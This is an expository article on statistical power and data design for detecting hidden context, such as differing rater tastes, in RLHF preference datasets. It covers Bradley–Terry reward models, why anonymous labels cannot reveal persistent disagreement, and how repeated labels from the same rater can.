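# Statistical power and data design for detecting hidden context in preference datasets

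## Preference comparisons, hidden context and statistical power

A preference dataset records people's choices between pairs of responses from an AI model. Developers use these datasets to train chatbots to give the kind of response people like, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The choices can depend on hidden context, which is anything that influenced them but isn't in the dataset, such as who the person was or which instructions they had read. Hidden context can go undetected because a dataset lacks the columns a test would need, or because it has the columns but too few choices for the test to detect an effect.

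### From choices to a reward model

A record begins with a comparison, which consists of a prompt and two candidate responses. A person, called the rater, reads both responses and picks one. That choice is the label, coded +1 for one response and −1 for the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that response. Training usually uses only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

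Developers typically use these records to fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. They take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the choices. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the history in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*:

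P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, r(x, A) is A's score for that prompt, exp is the exponential function, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater chooses A. This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it, and a score is only meaningful relative to the other. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2.

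Developers fit the model by finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Each record adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a further penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

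Companies still use these methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers fit Bradley–Terry reward models to preference data and use the scores to guide training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

The formula uses the same function r for all raters. Liu and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that all raters share the same preferences and disagree only by chance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. They grant that it has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree. Many pipelines also keep only the majority's choice on each comparison, which discards the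 size of the split.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive as input. It writes the value of a response as u(a, z), where a is the model's input and z is the hidden context. The labels in the dataset then reflect an average over z.

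Four situations fall under this definition. Raters may respond to circumstances that the model cannot observe, such as the day of the week. A developer may pool labels that raters gave for different objectives. Raters may differ in what they want, in which case z is the rater's identity. Or a single rater may be noisy, valuing the same response slightly differently from one occasion to the next.

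Pooling preferences collected under different objectives can make a reward model favor harmful responses more often. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains one set of choices for the more helpful response and another for the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each set and a third on both together, then used the models to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on the pooled labels. On ordinary requests, however, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful response only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Pooling therefore improved helpfulness, but nobody could tell from the pooled data alone how much it increased the preference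 for harmful responses.

The definition includes noise, which makes it broader than a test of heterogeneity can use. In the paper's noise model, each judgement has a fresh random error, so the rater has no stable trait to detect. A test of heterogeneity looks only for persistent differences between raters. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) calls the size of these differences persistent disagreement, written τ. If every rater labelled the same comparison many times, τ would be the variance across raters of their average labels. If every rater chooses each response half the time, all the averages are 0 and so is τ. If half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, the averages are +1 and −1, and τ is 1. Both populations produce evenly split labels, and Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis can tell them apart when no two labels can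 be traced to the same rater.

Raters often change their judgments when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons of chatbot responses a second time after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With 75 comparisons, the overall rate could easily be off by ten percentage points, but it would still be well below 100%. So when two raters disagree, each may well give a different answer if asked again a week later.

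A hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrates the harm that persistent differences can do. A company trains an assistant for college admissions on its customers' choices. Some comparisons involve information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the customers are high-income and would rather see something else. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that reading about the grant leaves a high-income student 1 unit worse off and a low-income student 20 units better off. The average student then gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80% of the labels go against the grant, so the fitted score for leaving it out is higher by log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. That gap would be the same whether the low-income students gained 2 units or 2,000. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly better for most users but may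 deprive the others of their way of paying for college.

In general, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, unrestricted score for every response. Halpern and colleagues trace the proof's central identity to Zermelo.

This does not mean that a developer should always give strong minority preferences more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they prove that comparisons alone are not, in general, enough to determine which response has the higher average benefit. Recording income would not solve that problem, but it would show that the dissenting 20% of labels came from a particular group. Without that record, the same 80–20 split could also come from people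 who all choose the grant one time in five.

### Power, in twenty coin tosses

Suppose a developer suspects that a rater favors either long or short responses. The rater labels 20 comparisons, each between a long and a short response of equal quality. Under the null hypothesis that length makes no difference to the rater, the 20 choices behave like tosses of a fair coin. A fair coin tossed 20 times has a 4.1% chance of landing heads at least 15 times or at most 5 times. A test that reports a length preference whenever the rater chooses the long response at least 15 times or at most 5 times therefore has a false-positive rate of 4.1%.

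Now suppose the rater does care about length. The distance between the truth and the null hypothesis is the effect size: a rater who chooses the long response 80% of the time shows a larger effect than one who does so 60% of the time. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size when it exists. Exact or near-exact binomial calculations give these values:

| Labels | Announce a finding at | False-positive rate | Power if the true share is 60% | 70% | 80% |
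|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 or more, 5 or fewer | 4.1% | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 50 | 33 or more, 17 or fewer | 3.3% | 24% | 78% | 99% |
| 200 | 115 or more, 85 or fewer | 4.0% | 79% | over 99% | over 99% |

*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the conventional error rates as a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, which means 80% power. Twenty labels are roughly enough to detect an 80% share at that standard, but detecting a 60% share takes about 200. Halving the distance from an even split, from 20 percentage points to 10, quadruples the number of labels needed. A null result from 20 labels is only weak evidence against a modest preference, because the test would miss a 60% share 87% of the time.

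The researcher chooses the number of labels and the false-positive rate but has to guess the effect size. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, calls the effect size the most uncertain of the three. Effect sizes are no easier to guess for preference data.

The coin test also misses differences between raters that cancel out in the pooled share. Suppose there are two equally large rater types, meaning groups whose members share the same choice probabilities, and one type chooses the long response 70% of the time while the other chooses it 30% of the time. With one label from each of 200 raters, the expected pooled share is 50%, exactly as under the null hypothesis. The test will reject the null in about 4% of attempts, and even with 200,000 raters it would reject no more often than its false-positive rate. A test for heterogeneity has to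 measure how raters spread around the pooled share. The type effect δ describes that spread for two equal and opposed types, where one type chooses a response with probability (1 + δ)/2 and the other with (1 − δ)/2. In the example, δ is 0.4, the raters' average labels are +0.4 and −0.4, and τ is δ², or 0.16.

### Raters, comparisons and repeats

With one rater, sample size is a single number. With many raters and many comparisons it is several, and power depends on all of them. Four letters describe a balanced design:

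- *R* is the number of raters.
- *n* is the number of comparisons each rater sees.
- *k* is the number of raters who see each comparison.
- *m* is the number of labels one rater gives to one comparison.

The design then has *Rn*/*k* distinct comparisons and *Rnm* labels. With 100 raters, 30 comparisons each, 3 raters per comparison and no second labels (*m* = 1), that makes 1,000 distinct comparisons and 3,000 labels. A developer could also get 3,000 labels from 50 raters who each label 30 comparisons twice, which would cover 500 distinct comparisons with 3 raters per comparison. Or 3,000 people could give one label each. Researchers could use these three equally large datasets to answer very different questions.

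A repeat occurs when the same rater labels the same comparison more than once (*m* ≥ 2). Overlap occurs when more than one rater labels the same comparison (*k* ≥ 2). People sometimes call both "multiple annotations", but only repeats measure a rater's wavering separately. Disagreements between raters mix wavering with lasting differences of taste.

### Existence, membership and content

A developer looking for hidden context in a dataset may be asking at least three different questions: whether raters differ persistently, which raters belong together, and what each group prefers. A dataset can be enough to determine whether differences exist but still be useless for sorting raters into groups.

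Hayashida and Sugasawa (2026), in *Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures*, study populations in which each person belongs to one of two hidden groups and makes a fixed number of yes-or-no choices. Recruiting more people adds evidence that two groups exist, but it doesn't add information about which group a given person belongs to, because that comes from the person's own choices. When the gap between the groups is small, the evidence each person contributes that the groups exist shrinks with the fourth power of the gap, so halving the gap means recruiting 16 times as many people for the same evidence. Halving the gap also cuts the information about each person's membership to a quarter, which recruiting more people can't restore. A standard statistical criterion can therefore correctly select two groups even when the best possible sorting of individuals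 is hardly better than guessing.

For the two types with δ = 0.4, suppose optimistically that the analyst already knows which response each type favours in every comparison. The analyst would then assign a rater to the correct type 70% of the time with one label from that rater, 84% with 5 labels and 95% with 15. If δ is only 0.2, 15 labels give 79%. Adding more raters would not change these percentages.

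Work on mixtures of normal distributions supports the same conclusion, although its exact thresholds are for continuous measurements and do not carry over to binary labels. *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models* (2014) finds that detecting a mixture requires much less separation between groups than sorting its members does. *Curse of Heterogeneity* (2018) concludes that where no test can detect the groups, no method can reliably sort their members or estimate their profiles. It therefore makes sense to check whether a design has the power to detect differences before planning anything that relies on groups.

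Learning what each group prefers requires labels from every group on the prompts that matter. One method extends the Bradley–Terry formula to give each group its own scores and its own share of the population, but Fang and colleagues call such mixtures notoriously difficult to analyse. Even if every rater could be sorted into the right group, a random sample would have to be large to include enough members of a small group. Estimating a group's share of choices on one comparison to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 labels from that group if its members are nearly evenly split. Getting 96 labels from the low-income fifth of the admissions customers would take about 480 raters drawn at random. A company that knew its customers' incomes beforehand could recruit the 96 directly.

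## What labels without rater identifiers can show

To sort raters into types, an analyst needs several labels from each rater and has to know that the same person gave them. Anonymous labels can't be linked this way because they don't carry even a pseudonym. They show how opinion divides on each comparison, but not whether raters hold different views or each of them wavers, and collecting more anonymous labels doesn't help.

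### An even split on one comparison

An even split between responses A and B could arise because every rater picks A half the time, or because half the raters always pick A and the other half always pick B.

A developer draws *k* raters at random and collects one label from each. In the coin-tossing population, each label has a 50% chance of being A. The chance is the same in the divided population, because half the raters always pick A. The draws are independent in both cases, so the number of A labels follows the same binomial distribution. With ten raters, the chance of eight or more A labels is 5.5% in either population. With 10,000 raters, the share of A labels is very close to 50% in both, with the same margin of error.

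The same holds for any population. If raters differ in their probability of choosing A, a randomly drawn rater chooses A with the average of those probabilities, and the number of A labels is binomial with that average as its success probability. This distribution doesn't depend on how much raters vary around the average.

Low agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence of different tastes. Two randomly drawn raters disagree half the time in both the coin-tossing population and the divided one. Adding comparisons doesn't help. If five raters label each of 1,000 comparisons, the counts may vary more than they would under a single binomial distribution, but that only shows that some comparisons are more one-sided than others.

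The argument assumes, among other things, that no two labels can be linked. A developer may still be able to link labels without rater identifiers if the file keeps each rater's labels together in one batch.

It also assumes independent draws from a large population. Suppose a company instead asks the same 100 employees to vote twice on one comparison, by secret ballot. If the employees disagree with each other but each has a fixed preference, the two totals match exactly, whereas if each employee votes by coin toss, the totals typically differ by five or six votes. The company can't link a ballot to a person, but it knows that both totals came from the same people.

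Finally, the argument assumes that the dataset records nothing else about the raters. A column for income or country can reveal part of the disagreement without identifying anyone, as a calculation below shows.

### The theorem on anonymous labels

Saravanan and colleagues generalize the argument and add a third explanation for a split, which is that some raters have no preference but the interface makes them choose. In their model, a rater's true response to a comparison is +1, −1 or 0, where 0 covers ties, refusals and responses that the rater can't compare. Three quantities describe the population:

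- μ is the average true response, which runs from −1 to +1.
- τ is persistent disagreement, the variance between raters of their average response.
- α is the share of true responses that are 0.

When the interface forces a choice, a rater whose true response is 0 tosses a fair coin. The probability of a +1 label is then (1 + μ)/2, so enough anonymous labels determine μ. Nothing else about the population affects the labels. The theorem gives the exact range that remains open for the other two quantities:

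α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Every pair of values in this range occurs in some population that produces the same labels. A rater who has no preference a fraction *a* of the time has an average response between −(1 − *a*) and 1 − *a*. Squaring a number between −1 and 1 never increases its size, so the mean of the squared averages is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from that mean gives τ, so τ is at most 1 − α − μ². A population reaches this limit if each member always picks A, always picks B or never has a preference. If all raters are identical, τ = 0, and mixtures of these two kinds of population give the values between.

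For an even split, μ = 0 and the condition becomes τ + α ≤ 1. The coin-tossing population has τ = 0 and α = 0, the divided population has τ = 1 and α = 0, and a population in which nobody ever has a preference has τ = 0 and α = 1. If 30% of true responses are "no preference", τ can still be anything from 0 to 0.7.

Lopsided comparisons leave less room:

| Share of labels for A | μ | Largest possible α | Largest possible τ |
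|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Anonymous labels can set an upper bound on persistent disagreement between raters. If 95% of the labels on a comparison agree, raters can't differ much on it. But the lower bound is always zero, so these labels can never show that raters differ at all.

Assuming that raters with no preference choose by a fair coin flip is optimistic, as Saravanan and colleagues point out. Suppose that 40% of raters have no preference and always pick the response on the left, while the rest split evenly between the two responses. The left-hand response then gets 70% of the labels although the average preference is zero, so even the estimate of μ is wrong.

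Their corollary is that any test for a divided population has an error rate of at least 50% either when the raters are coin tossers or when they are divided. Suppose a test returns "divided" with probability *q* when the raters are coin tossers. The labels have the same distribution in the divided population, so the test returns "divided" with probability *q* there too. Its error rates are *q* for coin tossers and 1 − *q* for the divided population, which cannot both be below 50%. A test with a 5% false-positive rate therefore has 5% power, whether the developer collects 20 labels or 20 million.

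The right response to disagreement depends on its cause. A developer might average out noise, personalize the chatbot for people with different tastes, or ask for more information when raters have no clear preference. Saravanan and colleagues simulated all three situations with matching values of μ. Even with 512 anonymous labels per comparison, a rule using only those labels chose the right action about as often as chance. They built the simulation from their own proofs, so it illustrates the theorem but isn't independent evidence for it.

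Recording which group each rater belongs to can raise the lower bound on τ above zero. Suppose that 80% of the admissions company's customers are high-income and prefer to leave out the Pell Grant information 90% of the time, while the low-income customers prefer this 40% of the time. Overall, 80% of labels favor leaving it out. If +1 means leaving it out and −1 means including it, the groups' average labels are 0.8 and −0.2, and the overall average is 0.6. The variance between groups is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so τ must lie between 0.16 and 0.64. The company could calculate this from an income column without rater identifiers, but it would have had to suspect that income mattered when it designed the form.

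### Strength of preference

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people with strong preferences choose more consistently than people with weak ones, so choice frequencies carry some information about preference strength. But even if every rater follows the formula exactly, anonymous labels can be insufficient to determine which response is better on average.

In one hypothetical population, 60% of raters score B above A by 1.5 points and 40% score A above B by 3.72 points. The first group picks A 18% of the time and the second picks A 98% of the time, so raters pick A 50% of the time overall. A's average score is higher by 0.59 points. Swapping the names of the two responses gives a second population in which the labels still split evenly, but B's average score is higher by 0.59 points. A developer with only anonymous labels on this comparison could not determine which population is the real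 one.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They assume that each rater belongs to a type with its own scores, and that choice probabilities change continuously with the gap between scores. They prove that without information about the raters, no procedure is guaranteed to beat random guessing by any fixed margin when ranking responses by their average score across raters. This holds even if the number of labels the procedure needs can depend on the average scores, though not on how individual raters differ.

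One of their proofs starts with a population in which everyone scores A above B by 1 point, so that A gets 73% of the labels. It then multiplies everyone's scores by 100 and adds 99 indifferent people for each original member. The average gap is still 1 point, but A now gets only 50.5% of the labels. With a factor of 1,000, A gets 50.05%. As the factor grows, the labels become nearly indistinguishable from coin tosses, whether the original population prefers A or B. A procedure with a fixed number of labels would therefore have to recover opposite rankings from nearly the same data.

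Shirali and colleagues also consider the more modest goal of estimating how much the score gap varies between raters. Knowing that variance would let a developer partly correct direct preference optimization for differences in taste. They prove that no M-estimator can estimate it consistently from anonymous labels. An M-estimator adds up a penalty for each record and picks the estimate with the smallest total, as maximum likelihood and least squares do. With unlimited data, the total depends on the raters only through their average choice probabilities. In the example above, the variance of the gap is about 6.5. It would be 0 if all raters were indifferent, but the average choice probability is 50% in both cases.

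The proof covers only M-estimators, which include most practical learning methods. Average choice probabilities might carry more information when a dataset contains many comparisons among the same responses. Shirali and colleagues suggest that further assumptions might make types identifiable from anonymous data.

### Can assumptions replace identifiers?

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the best support for inferring rater types from labels without rater identifiers. It assumes exactly two rater types, each following the Bradley–Terry formula. It proves that if raters compare at least five responses in every possible pairing, the average choice probabilities almost always determine both types' scores and the share of raters in each type.

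Four responses are too few because they give fewer equations than unknowns. Only gaps between scores matter, so with four responses each of the two types has three free scores, and the share of one type is the seventh unknown. Four responses form six pairs, and each pair supplies one equation. Five responses give ten equations for nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry. They checked one numerical example by computer and proved that the result extends to almost all other values, and then to larger numbers of responses.

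This doesn't contradict Shirali and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly, and set aside how many labels are needed to estimate them. They also allow only two types, whereas the dilution argument can add a third.

Their result is generic, which means that it holds for almost all scores and shares, and a random draw has zero probability of landing on an exception. But the exceptions include a very natural case, in which two equally common types have exactly opposite scores. If one type picks A over B with probability 0.7, the other does so with probability 0.3, and the average is 50%. The same is true of every pair, no matter how many responses the raters compare or how strongly they feel. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that pairwise choices can't identify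 every two-type population, even if the dataset also contains choices of a favorite from the full set of responses.

Away from these exceptions, the labels needed can range from a handful to far more than anyone would collect. One way to look for a mixture uses a property of the Bradley–Terry formula that Shirali and colleagues describe. For three responses, a single set of scores implies

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = P(A over C) × P(C over B) × P(B over A)

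A mixture of types can violate this equation. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types, where one type scores the three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the other scores them 1, 2 and 4. The two products are 0.0478 and 0.0491. By a standard approximation, detecting that difference with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would take nearly 300,000 labels on each of the three pairs.

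Other mixtures are far easier to detect. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB respectively, and always choose the response they rank higher. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the labels. No single set of scores allows such a cycle, and about 25 labels per pair would be enough to detect it. But the dataset must contain all three pairings, which is impossible with only two responses per prompt.

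Even a clear violation doesn't prove that raters differ, because identical raters who each chose with the observed average probabilities would produce the same pattern. They might not follow the Bradley–Terry formula if, for example, they judge accuracy when comparing A with B and tone when comparing B with C. A violation therefore shows either that raters differ or that individuals don't follow the formula. To find out which, a developer would need several labels known to come from the same person. This seems to me the decisive weakness of replacing identifiers with assumptions, because testing the assumptions requires the identifiers.

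Rankings carry more information than separate choices because the analyst knows that one person made all the comparisons in a ranking, which makes them linked labels. But rankings can still be too short to identify a mixture of rater types. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to rankings by having a rater pick a favorite, then a favorite from what remains, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of *T* types under this model is not identifiable from rankings of 2*T* − 1 or fewer options. Rankings must therefore include at least four options for two types, six for three types and eight for four types.

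Their result casts doubt on a published analysis of an Irish election, which fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. A different set of blocs might fit those ballots equally well. As with pairwise choices, the result is more favorable if one ignores rare exceptions, and rankings of eight options are then enough to identify up to six types.

In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in an experiment with a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B. They created artificial responses with a separate score for each of two, three or four types. They then trained the model on rankings of two to eight responses and measured how well it assigned new rankings to the correct type. With pairwise comparisons, the model did no better than random guessing when there were three or four types. Longer rankings let it recover the types.

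They also give an example of how information is lost. In one population, half the raters rank four responses ABCD and half rank them BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half rank them BACD. If each rater ranks only two or three of the responses, the two populations produce identical data. Only rankings of all four responses show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

The model in the experiment had to assign each record to a type, which is harder than detecting hidden context. The chance-level results show that pairwise records are useless for sorting by type in this setup, but they would not by themselves rule out detection.

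Li and colleagues propose lengthening short rankings with extra responses from a base model, a language model that hasn't yet been trained on preferences. They place these responses at the bottom without asking any rater, so part of the added information comes from assuming that the extra responses are worse than the existing ones. On two preference datasets, their full method improved clustering accuracy by an average of 43.7% over simpler models. But when they scored the extra responses with a trained ranking model, roughly one in five did not fall below the existing ones, which suggests the assumption is sometimes false.

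### Distributional preference learning

The most serious challenge to the impossibility argument is distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues that appears to detect hidden context in anonymous labels. Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one, and it can widen the range when labels on similar responses conflict.

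They tried two versions. The mean-and-variance version describes the scores of a response by a normal distribution with mean *s* and variance *v*. It predicts choices with the formula

P(A over B) = Φ[(s_A − s_B) / √(v_A + v_B)]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Both learn from ordinary preference records.

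To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = Var(s) / [Var(s) + average v]

Here Var(s) is the variance of the mean scores across responses. The value of r² approaches 1 when the mean scores differ a lot and each response has a narrow range of scores. It approaches 0 when the ranges are wide compared with the differences between mean scores. They interpret 1 − r² as the share of variation that comes from hidden context.

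They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context was whether a label reflected helpfulness or harmlessness. With the original data, the models could often guess the objective from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit bad behavior. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original rater, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. The resulting values of r² were:

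| Labels used for training | Mean-and-variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, which is evidence that the measure responds to hidden context. But the researchers could interpret the drop only because they knew each label's objective and could train separate models for comparison. A developer with only the combined data would see a value of 0.53 and have nothing to compare it with. The categorical model also gave 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone.

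Noise and persistent differences between raters can also produce the same low r². Suppose A has a mean score of 1 and B a mean score of 0, each with variance 0.5. The formula gives A an 84% chance of winning. In one population, every rater forms a fresh impression of both responses on each occasion, so everyone picks A 84% of the time. In another, each rater has fixed personal scores, so 84% of raters always pick A and 16% always pick B. With one label per rater, both populations produce the same data, the same fitted model and the same r² of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one third. Persistent disagreement is 0 in the first population and 0.53 in the second. A larger language model wouldn't help, because the records are identical.

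The measure still works as Siththaranjan and colleagues intended, since they count noise as hidden context. In a simulation, they gave some artificial responses a value that was either high or zero with equal probability, and the method correctly assigned those responses wide ranges. They say this setup could model either irrational judgments or unobserved variables.

The value of r² also depends on which responses the developer compares. Suppose that all raters share the same tastes and make random errors with variance 1. If the quality of the responses has variance 4, r² is 4/5, or 0.8. If the responses are more alike and their quality has variance 0.25, r² is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the raters are the same. A developer who replaced weak responses with better ones that were closer to each other in quality could therefore see r² fall sharply and mistakenly conclude that the raters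 had conflicting values.

Training choices can also shift the result. The researchers stabilized the categorical version by rewarding it for spreading probability more evenly over the ten scores. That tends to widen the ranges and may partly explain its lower r² values. A model that fails to learn a predictable pattern can also treat what it missed as variation in the scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses with the widest ranges. The method seems useful for this because it helps a developer find conflicting labels, even though it can't show why they conflict. They also used the ranges to make the reward model more cautious, by judging each response by a score near the bottom of its range. With the combined labels, the cautious categorical model preferred the harmful response for 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, down from 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. Its accuracy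 on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. A developer can use this approach without knowing why labels conflict, but it also penalizes harmless responses that raters found hard to judge.

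## What is gained when labels are linked to the same rater

If a developer asks every rater to judge the same comparison twice, a rater's two labels will match half the time in the coin-tossing population and every time in the divided population. A handful of these linked pairs can therefore distinguish the two populations, which even millions of anonymous labels can't do.

### The covariance identity

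Call a rater's average label on a comparison the rater's lean, *b*. Across raters, *b* has mean μ and variance τ. Suppose that, for any given rater, the two labels Y₁ and Y₂ are independent, like two tosses of the same biased coin. Their covariance then follows in three steps:

1. For a rater with lean *b*, the product Y₁Y₂ averages *b* × *b*, or *b*².
2. Across all raters, the product averages μ² + τ, because the mean of a square is the squared mean plus the variance.
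3. Each label averages μ, so Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = (μ² + τ) − μ² = τ.

Saravanan and colleagues prove this identity without assuming the Bradley–Terry formula, a fixed number of rater types, or even that responses have scores.

Disagreement rates give a more practical version. The product of two labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so they differ with probability (1 − average product)/2. For two different raters the average product is μ². Therefore:

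- Two different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2.
- A rater disagrees with their own earlier label with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

The first rate minus the second is τ/2, so an analyst can estimate persistent disagreement by doubling this difference.

Take two equally common types, one choosing A with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. Two randomly drawn raters disagree 50% of the time. A rater of either type contradicts their own earlier label with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The gap is 8 percentage points, so τ is 0.16. This is how repeated labels would look in three populations that all split evenly:

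| Population | Both labels A | Both labels B | One of each | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Half choose A with probability 0.7, half with 0.3 | 29% | 29% | 42% | 0.16 |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 |

An eight-point gap is small for a population in which one half picks A more than twice as often as the other. Measuring the gap reliably takes many pairs.

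The calculation needs overlap between raters as well as repeats. If identical raters all choose A with probability 0.7, they contradict themselves 42% of the time, as the two types do, but different raters also disagree 42% of the time. A developer who had each comparison judged twice by a single rater could measure only how often raters contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, people changed their preference in 32% of cases. If different raters also disagreed in 32% of cases on the same comparisons, τ would average zero. If they disagreed in 50% of cases, the highest average rate possible for independent raters, τ would average 0.36.

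The obvious estimate of τ is the average product of the repeated labels minus the square of the average anonymous label. Saravanan and colleagues calculate that this estimate is too low by (1 − μ²)/N on average, where N is the number of anonymous labels. With an even split and 20 labels, the bias is 0.05, nearly a third of the true value in the example. It arises because squaring the average multiplies each label by itself. Replacing the square with the average product over pairs of different raters removes the bias.

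To link two labels, a developer needs only a tag showing that they came from the same person, not a permanent rater identifier. The developer can collect tagged pairs on a small part of the data and leave the rest anonymous.

### Repeats and labels on different comparisons

Raters more often label many different comparisons than the same one twice. When a rater labels two different comparisons, the covariance of the labels equals the covariance of the rater's leans on those comparisons. It measures whether opinions on different comparisons are related, not whether they are stable.

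Suppose that both comparisons are between a long response and a short one, and that the same half of the raters picks the long one with probability 0.7 each time. The covariance is again 0.16, and a rater makes the same choice of length 58% of the time. Now suppose that the second comparison is instead between a formal response and a casual one, and that taste in formality is independent of taste in length. Persistent disagreement is still 0.16 on each comparison, but the covariance between them is zero, so only repeats of the same comparison would reveal the disagreement. But repeats of each comparison can't show whether people who like long responses also like formal ones. A developer would need to know this to predict a person's choices on new prompts.

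The covariance between two comparisons can't exceed √(τ₁τ₂) in absolute value, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the persistent disagreements on each, so any nonzero covariance proves that raters differ persistently on both. Labels on different comparisons can therefore establish hidden context, but they can't rule it out, because the covariance can be zero even when raters differ persistently.

The coding of the labels also matters. If +1 means "response A" and the order of responses is random, the covariances between comparisons are randomly positive or negative and average near zero. The analyst has to recode the labels by some feature, such as which response is longer, and guess which feature is right. Repeated comparisons avoid this problem because +1 means the same thing both times.

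### From linked pairs to a corrected training objective

Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs to estimate how much the gap between two responses' scores varies across raters. They train a model, J, on pairs of comparisons labelled by the same person, to predict the probability that the person picks a given response in each. They then apply J to a pair made up of the same comparison twice. Let J₁ be the predicted probability that a rater picks A both times, and J₂ the probability that the rater picks A first and B second. Their Lemma 5.3 estimates the variance of the score gap as

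V = [J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²] / σ′(g)²

Here g is the average score gap across raters, σ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a gap into a choice probability, and σ′ is its slope. J₁ + J₂ is the share of raters who pick A, so the numerator is the variance across raters in the probability of picking A. This is the same covariance identity, but the labels run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to +1, so the numerator is τ/4.

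In the example with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, J₁ is 0.29 and J₂ is 0.21, so the numerator is 0.29 − 0.25 = 0.04. The slope at a gap of zero is 0.25, which gives V = 0.64. The types' actual score gaps are +0.85 and −0.85, with a variance of 0.72. The formula underestimates this variance because dividing by the squared slope treats the curve as a straight line, and the error grows as raters differ more. If 60% of raters score B above A by 1.5 points and 40% score A above B by 3.72, the formula gives about 2.9, while the true variance is 6.5.

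Standard direct preference optimization treats the share of raters who pick A as σ(g), which is wrong when raters differ, because the curve flattens out at large gaps. Suppose half the raters are indifferent and half score A higher by 2 points. The average gap is 1, but A gets 69% of the labels, from which the standard method infers a gap of 0.80. Shirali and colleagues add a term for the variance:

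P(A over B) ≈ σ(g) + ½ σ″(g) V

σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends, and it is negative when A leads. With V estimated from linked pairs, the inferred gap in this example rises to about 1.01.

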